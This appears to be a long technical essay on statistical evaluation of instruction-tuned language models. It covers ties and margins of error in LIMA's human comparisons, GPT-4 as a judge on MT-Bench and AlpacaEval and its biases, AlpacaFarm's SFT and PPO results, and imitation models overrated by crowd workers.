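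The point about GPT-4 is fair, and losing to it is weak evidence against a model tuned on a thousand examples. But that doesn't justify the way the abstract reports LIMA's results, and GPT-4 won more than three times as often as LIMA on the prompts that didn't end in a tie. The case for human evaluation doesn't resolve the objection about ties either, because every figure in the recount comes from the same human verdicts. The critic did concede that, under the hypothesis, a small set of examples need only tune a model "sufficiently", and that the paper never defines the word. By a low enough standard, tying or winning on 43% of prompts might be sufficient.

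### What a tie means

The phrase "equivalent or preferred" suggests that a tie is evidence of equal ability. Chatbot rating systems treat ties the same way. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a model's rating changes by K(y − E) after each comparison, where K is a constant, y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the score predicted from the current ratings. E is above ½ for the higher-rated model, so a draw lowers its rating and brings the two ratings closer together.

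Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether that is sensible. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that can search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that accept images. Draws made up between 30% and 40% of each set. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They did this for Elo and three other rating systems, once updating after every vote and once skipping the updates for draws.

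Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws were among the results to be predicted. The average relative gains were small, from 0.5% to 3.0%. With Elo on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. When Tang and colleagues instead skipped the same number of updates at random, accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement doesn't come from using fewer votes. Moving two ratings closer together after a draw seems to make them slightly worse.

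They also looked at when draws happen. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, which would raise a 35% chance of a draw to about 48%, and 35% more likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. Most of the other scores made no clear difference, though prompts with a subjectivity of 5 produced fewer draws. The gap between the two models' ratings barely mattered. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than elsewhere.

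LIMA's results fit this pattern. Its margin ranges from +27 points against Alpaca 65B to −39 against GPT-4, yet its share of ties stays between 21% and 25%, and it tied with GPT-4 slightly more often than with DaVinci003. All five comparisons used the same 300 prompts, so a fixed group of easy questions could explain much of this stability. The evidence isn't strong, because the critic's model predicts nearly the same result. With a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations, it gives 24% ties for two evenly matched models and 20% for a pair as unequal as LIMA and GPT-4. With 300 prompts, the uncertainty in a tie share of that size is about ±5 points.

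LIMA tied with GPT-4 on 25% of prompts, but if many of those prompts were easy questions, the ties can't show that LIMA has GPT-4's knowledge or skill. Two assistants can both give a good recipe for shakshuka even if one is more capable. A person who mostly asks such questions would still be well served by either assistant, which counts in LIMA's favour.

Ties can also result from how the judge is asked to rate answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the two answers directly and could choose A, B or a tie, it chose a tie for 3.9% of the pairs.

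The reference scores that came with the data favoured one answer in 3,662 of the ties in the separate scores, about 87%. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it picked a side 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 66.3% where the gap between reference scores was small to 94.1% where it was large. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier. LIMA's ties also have a different cause, since people were comparing the answers side by side and had a high bar for naming a winner. Still, Landesberg's result supports the critic's view that many ties conceal a preference, though it doesn't indicate whose answers LIMA's raters would have preferred.

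Ties matter less for ranking several models. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added artificial ties to comparisons of text-generation systems and counted each as half a win and half a loss. When half of all comparisons were ties, the resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the average ranking. For toxicity classifiers that could answer only yes or no, 88% of comparisons were ties, and a stable ranking needed many more comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov inserted their artificial ties at random, whereas real ones probably cluster on certain prompts. But LIMA's tie rate of 21–25% is well below 88%, and its five rivals come out in the same order under all four summaries. It is still unclear which side of 50% DaVinci003 and Bard belong on, and the number of prompts affects that as much as the ties do.

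### The sampling error of a lead

Another 300 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different results. To estimate how different, score each prompt +1 if LIMA wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. The average score is W − L, LIMA's lead. The average of the squared scores is W + L, because a win and a loss both square to 1 and a tie adds nothing. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, or W + L − (W − L)². For n independent prompts, the standard error of the lead is therefore

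SE = √[(W + L − (W − L)²) / n].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation, using per-question differences, whenever two models answer the same questions. For DaVinci003, W + L is 0.79 and W − L is 0.09, so the variance is 0.79 − 0.0081 = 0.7819. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 10.0 percentage points here.

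| Rival | LIMA's lead, in points | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | +27 | ±9.6 | +17 to +37 |
| DaVinci003 | +9 | ±10.0 | −1 to +19 |
| Bard | −9 | ±9.7 | −19 to +1 |
| Claude | −30 | ±9.4 | −39 to −21 |
| GPT-4 | −39 | ±8.8 | −48 to −30 |

Neither LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 nor its deficit against Bard is statistically significant at the 5% level. If two systems were equally good, a gap of at least 9 points in either direction would turn up in about 8% of such studies. Rounding in the published percentages doesn't change this. Even the most favourable counts that fit them, 133 wins and 104 losses, give a lead of 9.7 points, which is just short of significance. The results against Alpaca 65B, Claude and GPT-4 are clearly significant, even with a stricter threshold to allow for making five comparisons.

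Zhou and colleagues wrote that LIMA "outperforms" DaVinci003, but the human verdicts don't quite support that. Their hypothesis requires only that LIMA be competitive, though, and the interval makes it unlikely that DaVinci003 was ahead by more than about a point. The data support the claim that LIMA was at least roughly as good as this RLHF-trained model on these prompts.

The choice of summary can produce a spurious finding here. LIMA's tie-or-better rate against Bard was 58%, with a margin of about 6 points, so it is significantly above 50%. A researcher could conclude from this that LIMA does as well as Bard or better most of the time, although people preferred Bard's answers more often than LIMA's. Against DaVinci003, LIMA's tie-or-better rate is significantly above 50% and its strict win rate of 44% is significantly below it. Both tests are calculated correctly, but neither shows which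 model won more often. The lead W − L does, and so does the half-credit rate, which equals ½ + (W − L)/2 and therefore has half the lead's margin. Against DaVinci003, the half-credit rate is 54.5% ± 5.0, and dropping the ties gives 55.7% with a margin of about 6 points. Neither figure is significantly different from 50%.

### How many prompts are enough

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. With the same shares of wins, ties and losses as in the DaVinci003 comparison, it would be:

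| Prompts | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|
| 80 | ±19.4 points |
| 300 | ±10.0 points |
| 805 | ±6.1 points |

MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 prompts, and AlpacaEval has 805. Even a 15-point lead could be statistically insignificant on 80 prompts, whereas a 9-point lead would have been significant on 805.

Miller advises researchers to work out before an experiment whether it can detect the difference they care about. Zhou and colleagues would have needed about 760 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 9 points, and about 2,500 for a lead of 5 points. Their 300 prompts gave them that chance only for leads of about 14 points or more. The study was large enough to show that LIMA was worse than GPT-4, but too small to show whether it was better or worse than its closest rivals.

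Generating more answers per prompt would also have reduced the variance. Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers: Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where x is the average score a model would get on a question over many attempts, and σ² is the variance of its score around that average. Generating K answers to each question divides the σ² part by K. In an example with right-or-wrong scoring and questions spread evenly across all difficulties, two answers per question instead of one reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

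LIMA and the models it was compared with each gave one answer per prompt, so the 10-point margin of error already includes the random variation in those answers. Nobody can tell how much of the margin comes from that variation. If the proportions were the same as in Miller's example, judging two answers per prompt from each model would have reduced the margin to about 8 points. A 9-point lead would then have been significant, though the lead might well have changed too.

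### What the margin leaves out

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population of requests one cares about. LIMA's test prompts came mainly from one group of researchers and their friends, and one person's questions tend to resemble each other. Miller reports that on three benchmarks with related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, standard errors that accounted for the grouping were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as those that ignored it. Even the smallest of these factors would widen the DaVinci003 margin of error to 11 points. If ordinary users ask for different things than language-model researchers do, the estimate will also be off, and collecting more prompts from researchers would not reveal by how much.

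The raters raise the same problem. The spread of verdicts already includes random differences between them, but a shared preference, such as one for longer answers, pushes every verdict the same way. Such an effect can be large. Rerunning the comparison with GPT-4 as judge raised LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 by 22 points, more than twice the sampling margin, and made the lead clearly significant.

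In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against treating a model's verdicts as human ones in this way. In simulations, statistical tests run directly on a language model's scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", which is when researchers tend to feel safest. GPT-4 likewise widened the lead despite agreeing closely with LIMA's crowd workers.

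Arawjo recommends correcting for this with prediction-powered inference. A language model judges every prompt, people judge a smaller random sample, and the researcher uses the differences between their verdicts on that sample to correct the model's overall result. The confidence interval then includes the correction's uncertainty. Arawjo's software doesn't report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Zhou and colleagues had human verdicts on all 300 prompts, so they didn't need a correction, and the 9-point lead is the better estimate of what people preferred. Later studies that used only GPT-4 as the judge had no such estimate.

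The 1.96 in the interval comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a normal curve. Miller relies on the theorem for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average varies, but Arawjo found that it is also often unreliable below 100 items. With 300 prompts, the normal approximation does little harm. An exact binomial test, which doesn't use the normal curve, gives a p-value of about 0.09 instead of 0.08 for LIMA's roughly 132 wins and 105 losses against DaVinci003.

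## GPT-4 as judge in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Many later comparisons of small-data models use GPT-4 instead of human raters to judge the answers, usually on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, because it is far cheaper. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons take crowd workers about ten hours and cost $300, while GPT-4 takes 24 minutes and costs $13.60. Whether GPT-4's verdicts can replace human ones depends on how closely the two match and on whether a close match is evidence that the verdicts are right.

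### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up, so a model has to keep track of a conversation. One task is to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Without its 30 added dialogues, LIMA would probably have done poorly on these follow-ups.

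The usual MT-Bench score is an average rather than a win rate. GPT-4 marks each of a model's 160 replies from 1 to 10. Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, and GPT-4, marking its own answers, averaged 8.99.

In the pairwise version, GPT-4 reads two whole conversations and picks a winner or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each turn, but GPT-4 then mixed up the two assistants' earlier replies. In one case, a user asked an assistant for a plan based on the second idea it had suggested, and GPT-4 marked it down for not using the other assistant's second idea.

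### AlpacaEval and its baselines

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions that Dubois, Li and colleagues compiled in *AlpacaFarm*: 252 from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. All are single requests, and most are simple, such as a question about toys for imaginative play. To check that the mixture resembled real use, the researchers ran 11 systems on 200 instructions that people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca. Win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (R² = 0.97), though people trying out a demo probably don't make many hard requests.

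Every model answers the same instructions, and the judge compares each answer with a stored answer from one baseline model, in random order. In the first version, the baseline was DaVinci003 and GPT-4 had to pick a winner. There were no ties except between identical answers, which counted as half a win for each side. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, and the scoring uses the probability p that the judge assigns to preferring the model's answer:

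win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805.

An answer with p = 0.7 adds 0.7 of a win. As with the half-credit rate, 50% is the break-even mark.

Win rates depend heavily on the baseline. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% and Alpaca 7B had one of 26.5%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports 23.6% and 2.6% for the same models against GPT-4 Turbo. LIMA's 62.70% on AlpacaEval was against DaVinci003, so it is not comparable with scores against GPT-4 Turbo.

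There is no reliable way to convert win rates from one version of AlpacaEval to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of strength s beats a baseline of strength b with odds of s to b. Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels b, so the ratio should be the same for every baseline. But GPT-4's odds were 56 times Alpaca's in the first version and only 12 times in the second. The judge, its prompt and the scoring rule changed along with the baseline, so any of these could have caused the difference.

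A very strong baseline also makes weak models hard to tell apart. The bottom five systems on the March 2024 leaderboard had win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%, a range of about 14 wins in 805. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that a badly chosen baseline can lower the correlation with human rankings by as much as 0.30, and that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Ouyang and colleagues picked a baseline from the middle of their range, which seems to have been the right choice.

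Comparing every model with a single baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent from one pair to the next. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cases on AlpacaEval where the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When that happens, the ranking depends on which of the three is the baseline. Comparing the models with one another and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to all the results avoids this problem but takes many more comparisons.

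### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models. They define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn, the results were:

| Judges compared | With ties | Without ties |
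|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two different people | 63% | 81% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The left-hand column counts GPT-4's conflicting verdicts as ties, while the right-hand column excludes every pair that either judge called a tie. People usually quote the right-hand column, as Zheng and colleagues do when they report over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans. But it covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes in the GPT-4 comparison.

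Excluding ties hides most of the difference between a reliable judge and an unreliable one. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 84% for Claude-v1 and 83% for GPT-3.5. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude-v1 often contradicted itself when the two answers switched positions. The scoring rule counted those contradictions as ties, so excluding ties left fewer than half of the votes for measuring Claude-v1's agreement with users.

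Zheng and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about concluding from the 85% and 81% figures that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge who votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge who tends to side with the majority will therefore match individuals better than they match each other, even if that judge is no better than a typical member of the majority.

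*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), criticises the use of raw agreement altogether. They tested 21 judges, including models from spring 2026, and recommend Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench amounts to a κ of only about 0.48.

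The warning is useful, but chance explains less than half of that drop. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. Norman and colleagues left ties out of their agreement rate but seem to have included them in κ. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement. Chance agreement is then about 33%, so κ is 0.49, almost exactly the lower figure. The judges are therefore fairly good at picking the side that people picked, but much worse at predicting when people will call a tie.

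### Four weaknesses

Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for bias. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and showed the judges both answers in both orders. For verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded items above the originals. A judge failed this "repetitive list" test if it preferred the padded answer.

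| Result | Claude-v1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 23.8% | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Favoured whichever answer came first | 75.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Favoured whichever answer came second | 0.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Preferred the padded list | 91.3% | 91.3% | 8.7% |

The position test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which are often about equally good. When the answers came from different models, GPT-4 was consistent in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and the untuned LLaMA-13B. Position matters most when the models are close in quality, which is when people most need the benchmark to tell them apart. GPT-4 was also more consistent in mathematics and coding (86%) than in writing (42%) or the humanities (36%).

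MT-Bench and AlpacaEval handle this bias differently, but it affects the results of both. Suppose that a judge picks the first answer on 30% of prompts whatever it contains, and that model A should win 60% of the rest. In MT-Bench, the 30% become ties, so A wins 42% and loses 28%. In AlpacaEval, the random order gives A half of the 30%, for a win rate of 15 + 42 = 57%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 57% in MT-Bench too. Random order stops the bias from favouring either model, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%.

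Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 padded lists, and GPT-4 failed on two. The test only shows whether a judge notices blatant repetition, so GPT-4's low failure rate doesn't establish that it is nearly immune to verbosity bias. Real answers are longer because they contain extra examples, caveats and headings, which a judge can easily mistake for better content. In AlpacaEval's validation data, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 64% for human raters.

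The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is less clear. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Since the judges also favoured some other models, Zheng and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether self-preference was real. A proper test would need the same content in two models' styles, but rewriting an answer tends to change its quality.

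*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* includes a later check with three judges, all using GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. Self-preference of that size wouldn't change the ranking of very unequal models, but it could easily decide a comparison between models of similar quality.

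GPT-4 graded mathematics poorly. In 20 judgments on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. One question asked for the total cost when a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly worked out the parts as $100, $90 and $90, but then gave the total as $295, the same answer as the assistant it preferred. When asked only to solve the problem, it gave the correct total, $280.

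Prompting GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six, although GPT-4 sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Having GPT-4 answer the question in a separate prompt and then use that solution as a reference worked best, leaving three failures. This method only works for questions that the judge can solve.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a judge is right

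People and GPT-4 can agree because they make the same mistake. In Dubois and colleagues' data, human raters preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the language-model judges did so 64% of the time. Human raters preferred an answer with a list 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the judges. If some of those preferences are unwarranted, the judges and people sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

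AlpacaEval's documentation compares its GPT-4 judge with a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matches the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as an individual rater matches the majority of the others (65.7%). The GPT-4 judge matches the human majority 69.2% of the time. The rule is much worse than GPT-4 at ranking models. Across nine models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. The documentation concedes that nine models are too few for precise correlations, but a gap this large is still good evidence that GPT-4 does more than measure length. It isn't evidence that the human ranking is correct, and the maintainers found that their crowd workers often put style ahead of facts.

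Norman and colleagues' results show that two judges can agree with people about equally often but differ widely in accuracy. GPT-4o matched 83% of the human preferences on MT-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 85%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 96%.

Agreement also depends on how unequal the models are. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of decided verdicts when two models were close and on nearly 100% when one was far better. An overall average can hide this difference. If half the pairs were easy, with 98% agreement, and half were close, with 70%, the average would be 84%. MT-Bench's six models ranged from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA, so its validation included many easy pairs. A pair like LIMA and DaVinci003 is close.

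If a judge and a group of people agree on a share a of the decided prompts, their win rates can differ by at most 1 − a. The difference is zero if the disagreements for and against the model balance, and reaches 1 − a if they all go the same way. Agreement of 85% therefore allows a difference of up to 15 points, and agreement of 70% allows up to 30. Finding out which way the disagreements went requires comparing the win rates, as in the GPT-4 rerun of the LIMA study.

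When a participant's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the participant GPT-4's explanation. Participants found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. They may have learned something from the explanation, or it may just have sounded convincing. GPT-4's explanation of the bookshop problem is also clear and orderly, but it goes wrong in the last line.

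### AlpacaFarm: SFT and RLHF from the same model

AlpacaEval grew out of an experiment that comes much closer than LIMA to measuring what preference training adds. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples and used this SFT model as the starting point for several other methods. The SFT model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowd workers chose the better one.

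Most of the methods then trained a reward model on these choices. Best-of-n sampling leaves the SFT model unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Binary FeedME, a simpler method, has no reward model and continues SFT on the answers people preferred. Finally, crowd workers compared each method's answers to the 805 instructions with DaVinci003's, with no tie option.

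| Model | Win rate against DaVinci003, human judges |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

PPO gained 10.8 points over the SFT model. Each model's win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. When language models supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, the gain was almost the same, from 36.7% to 46.8%.

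These results give some support to both sides of the argument about small data. SFT produced by far the largest improvement, and five times as many examples brought no further gain, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found when they added more Stack Exchange data. But preference training then improved the model further. The method of preference training also mattered, since binary FeedME used the same human choices and produced a model that did worse than the one it started from.

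The PPO and SFT models share their pretraining, their first 10,000 examples and their test, so none of these can explain the gap. LIMA's comparisons with DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 lack these controls, and comparisons of unrelated products can be misleading. In Dubois and colleagues' table, ChatGPT scored 52.9% with the human judges, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter PPO model. This was probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, to make them comparable with the others, and the judges preferred long ones. On AlpacaEval, which has no such restriction, ChatGPT scored 86.1% and the same PPO model 41.2%.

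The PPO model's win rate against DaVinci003 fell from 55.1% in AlpacaFarm to 41.2% in AlpacaEval. AlpacaFarm used human judges and limited answers to 300 tokens. For AlpacaEval, the maintainers raised the limit, generated new answers from DaVinci003, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Even a win rate against a named baseline means little without the settings used to generate the baseline's answers.

The experiment can't show that PPO made the answers more accurate. Their average length grew from 278 characters to more than 600, and some of the 10.8 points are surely due to length. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that described Otto von Bismarck, Germany's first chancellor, as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether the training improved knowledge or faithfulness to facts.

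PPO may also have started from a model that was unusually easy to improve. Alpaca's training answers average 65 tokens, according to Zheng and colleagues, so an SFT model trained on them could gain a lot just by writing more. LIMA's examples are many times longer. PPO might add less than 10 points to a model that already writes long answers, but AlpacaFarm doesn't include such a model to test this on.

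As PPO and best-of-n pushed answers towards higher rewards, the human win rate rose and then fell, because the models had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, the win rate never fell. That prompt agreed with people more often than the mixed pool of 13 simulated judges did, but relying on it would have led researchers to keep training long after people had started to like the answers less. Its judgments were too consistent to imitate those of a group of people, whereas the pool reproduced the fall once the researchers reversed a quarter of its training labels at random.

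### Current judges

*Judging the Judges*, by Soumik (2026), tested five newer models for verbosity bias with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. Norman and colleagues happened to measure position bias in the same five models, defined as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50%.

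| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.008 |

Verbosity bias differs between judges in size and perhaps in direction. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference for padding, but with 50 pairs its score of −0.12 could be chance, so it may not penalize padding either. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama is too large to be chance. A fine-tuned model that writes long answers would probably get a higher win rate from Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro than from Claude for the same answers. The judges also responded to completeness, not just word count. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of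 the time.

Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They tested ordinary MT-Bench answers with one set of instructions, whereas Soumik kept the content fixed and changed the length. The near-zero figures are puzzling because longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge would normally show some correlation. Soumik's design is the better test of bias, though his sample is small.

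The two studies also seem to conflict on position bias. Soumik calls it negligible, at 0.04 or less for all five judges, while Norman and colleagues found 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning one position won 62.5% of the time. The explanation may be that Soumik used two identical answers. Zheng and colleagues noted that the judges of 2023 could already pass that test because they always declared a tie. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, which are more demanding, and found almost no position bias in Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) but a noticeable one in GPT-5.4 (0.083). Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, so a researcher who only checked for stable results would have missed its position bias.

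By autumn 2026, position bias had nearly disappeared from the newest judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and found that judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever changed their verdicts. The bias may return with typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight that they tested changed verdicts when the order changed.

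Judges' agreement with people has improved much less. On MT-Bench with ties included, GPT-4 matched 66% of the human labels in 2023, and Soumik's five judges matched between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge and the instructions. People agree with each other only 63% of the time on that measure, so even a much more capable judge has little room to do better.

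## Imitation models that human raters overrated

Tests of language-model judges usually take human preferences as the standard to match. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that standard. Crowd workers rated about 70% of one imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with answer keys, imitation models did little better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

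### Building copies of ChatGPT

Model imitation is SFT on answers that someone else's model generated. Alpaca and Vicuna are imitation models, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard. Many people in the technology industry took such claims to mean that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training their own imitations of ChatGPT.

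"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used ChatGPT answers gathered from the web rather than bought from OpenAI. Its main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, with 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public Discord servers. Its models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA, fine-tuned on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would be near the bottom of that range.

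### What the raters preferred

For the human comparison, 71 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw an answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better one or called the two equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The comparison used 255 prompts, none of them close to a training example. The researchers sensibly left out coding prompts because crowd workers can't reliably review code, but this also removed a subject in which a weak model's mistakes would have mattered a lot.

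The 70% is a tie-or-better rate, and Gudibande and colleagues don't report ties separately. ChatGPT won the other 30% of prompts, so the imitation model won more often than ChatGPT only if fewer than 40% of prompts were ties. If 25% were ties, roughly LIMA's share, the imitation model would have won 45% of prompts to ChatGPT's 30%. LIMA, which was built on a pretrained model five times the size, had a best tie-or-better rate of 65% against a commercial assistant. The two models faced different opponents and the tie option was worded differently, so these rates can't be used to rank them, but they show that a high tie-or-better rate was not hard to get in 2023.

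When GPT-4 judged the same prompts, its ratings followed the same trends, staying roughly flat as the imitation data grew and rising with the size of the pretrained model. Gudibande and colleagues say GPT-4 had a slightly larger preference for ChatGPT than the human raters did. That seems an understatement, since on their chart GPT-4 rates the 13B models as equal to or better than ChatGPT less than 50% of the time. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters might be due to GPT-4 declaring fewer ties.

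### The same models against an answer key

Natural Questions tests models on factual questions answerable from Wikipedia and gives a point only for answers that match the key exactly. A revised version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added a test of summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This test uses ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

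| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | matched to the task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | matched to the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation lowered both models' scores on Natural Questions, and the 13B model trained to imitate ChatGPT scored below the untuned 7B model. The researchers also ran MMLU, the HumanEval programming test and, in the revised version, the GSM8K school mathematics problems, but published those results only as charts. Adding imitation data improved scores little or lowered them, while larger pretrained models scored steadily higher.

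Summarization is a partial exception. Broad imitation closed 37% of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT, almost as much as the matched data did, though Gudibande and colleagues call the gain slight. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so a model can raise its score a good deal just by learning what a summary looks like.

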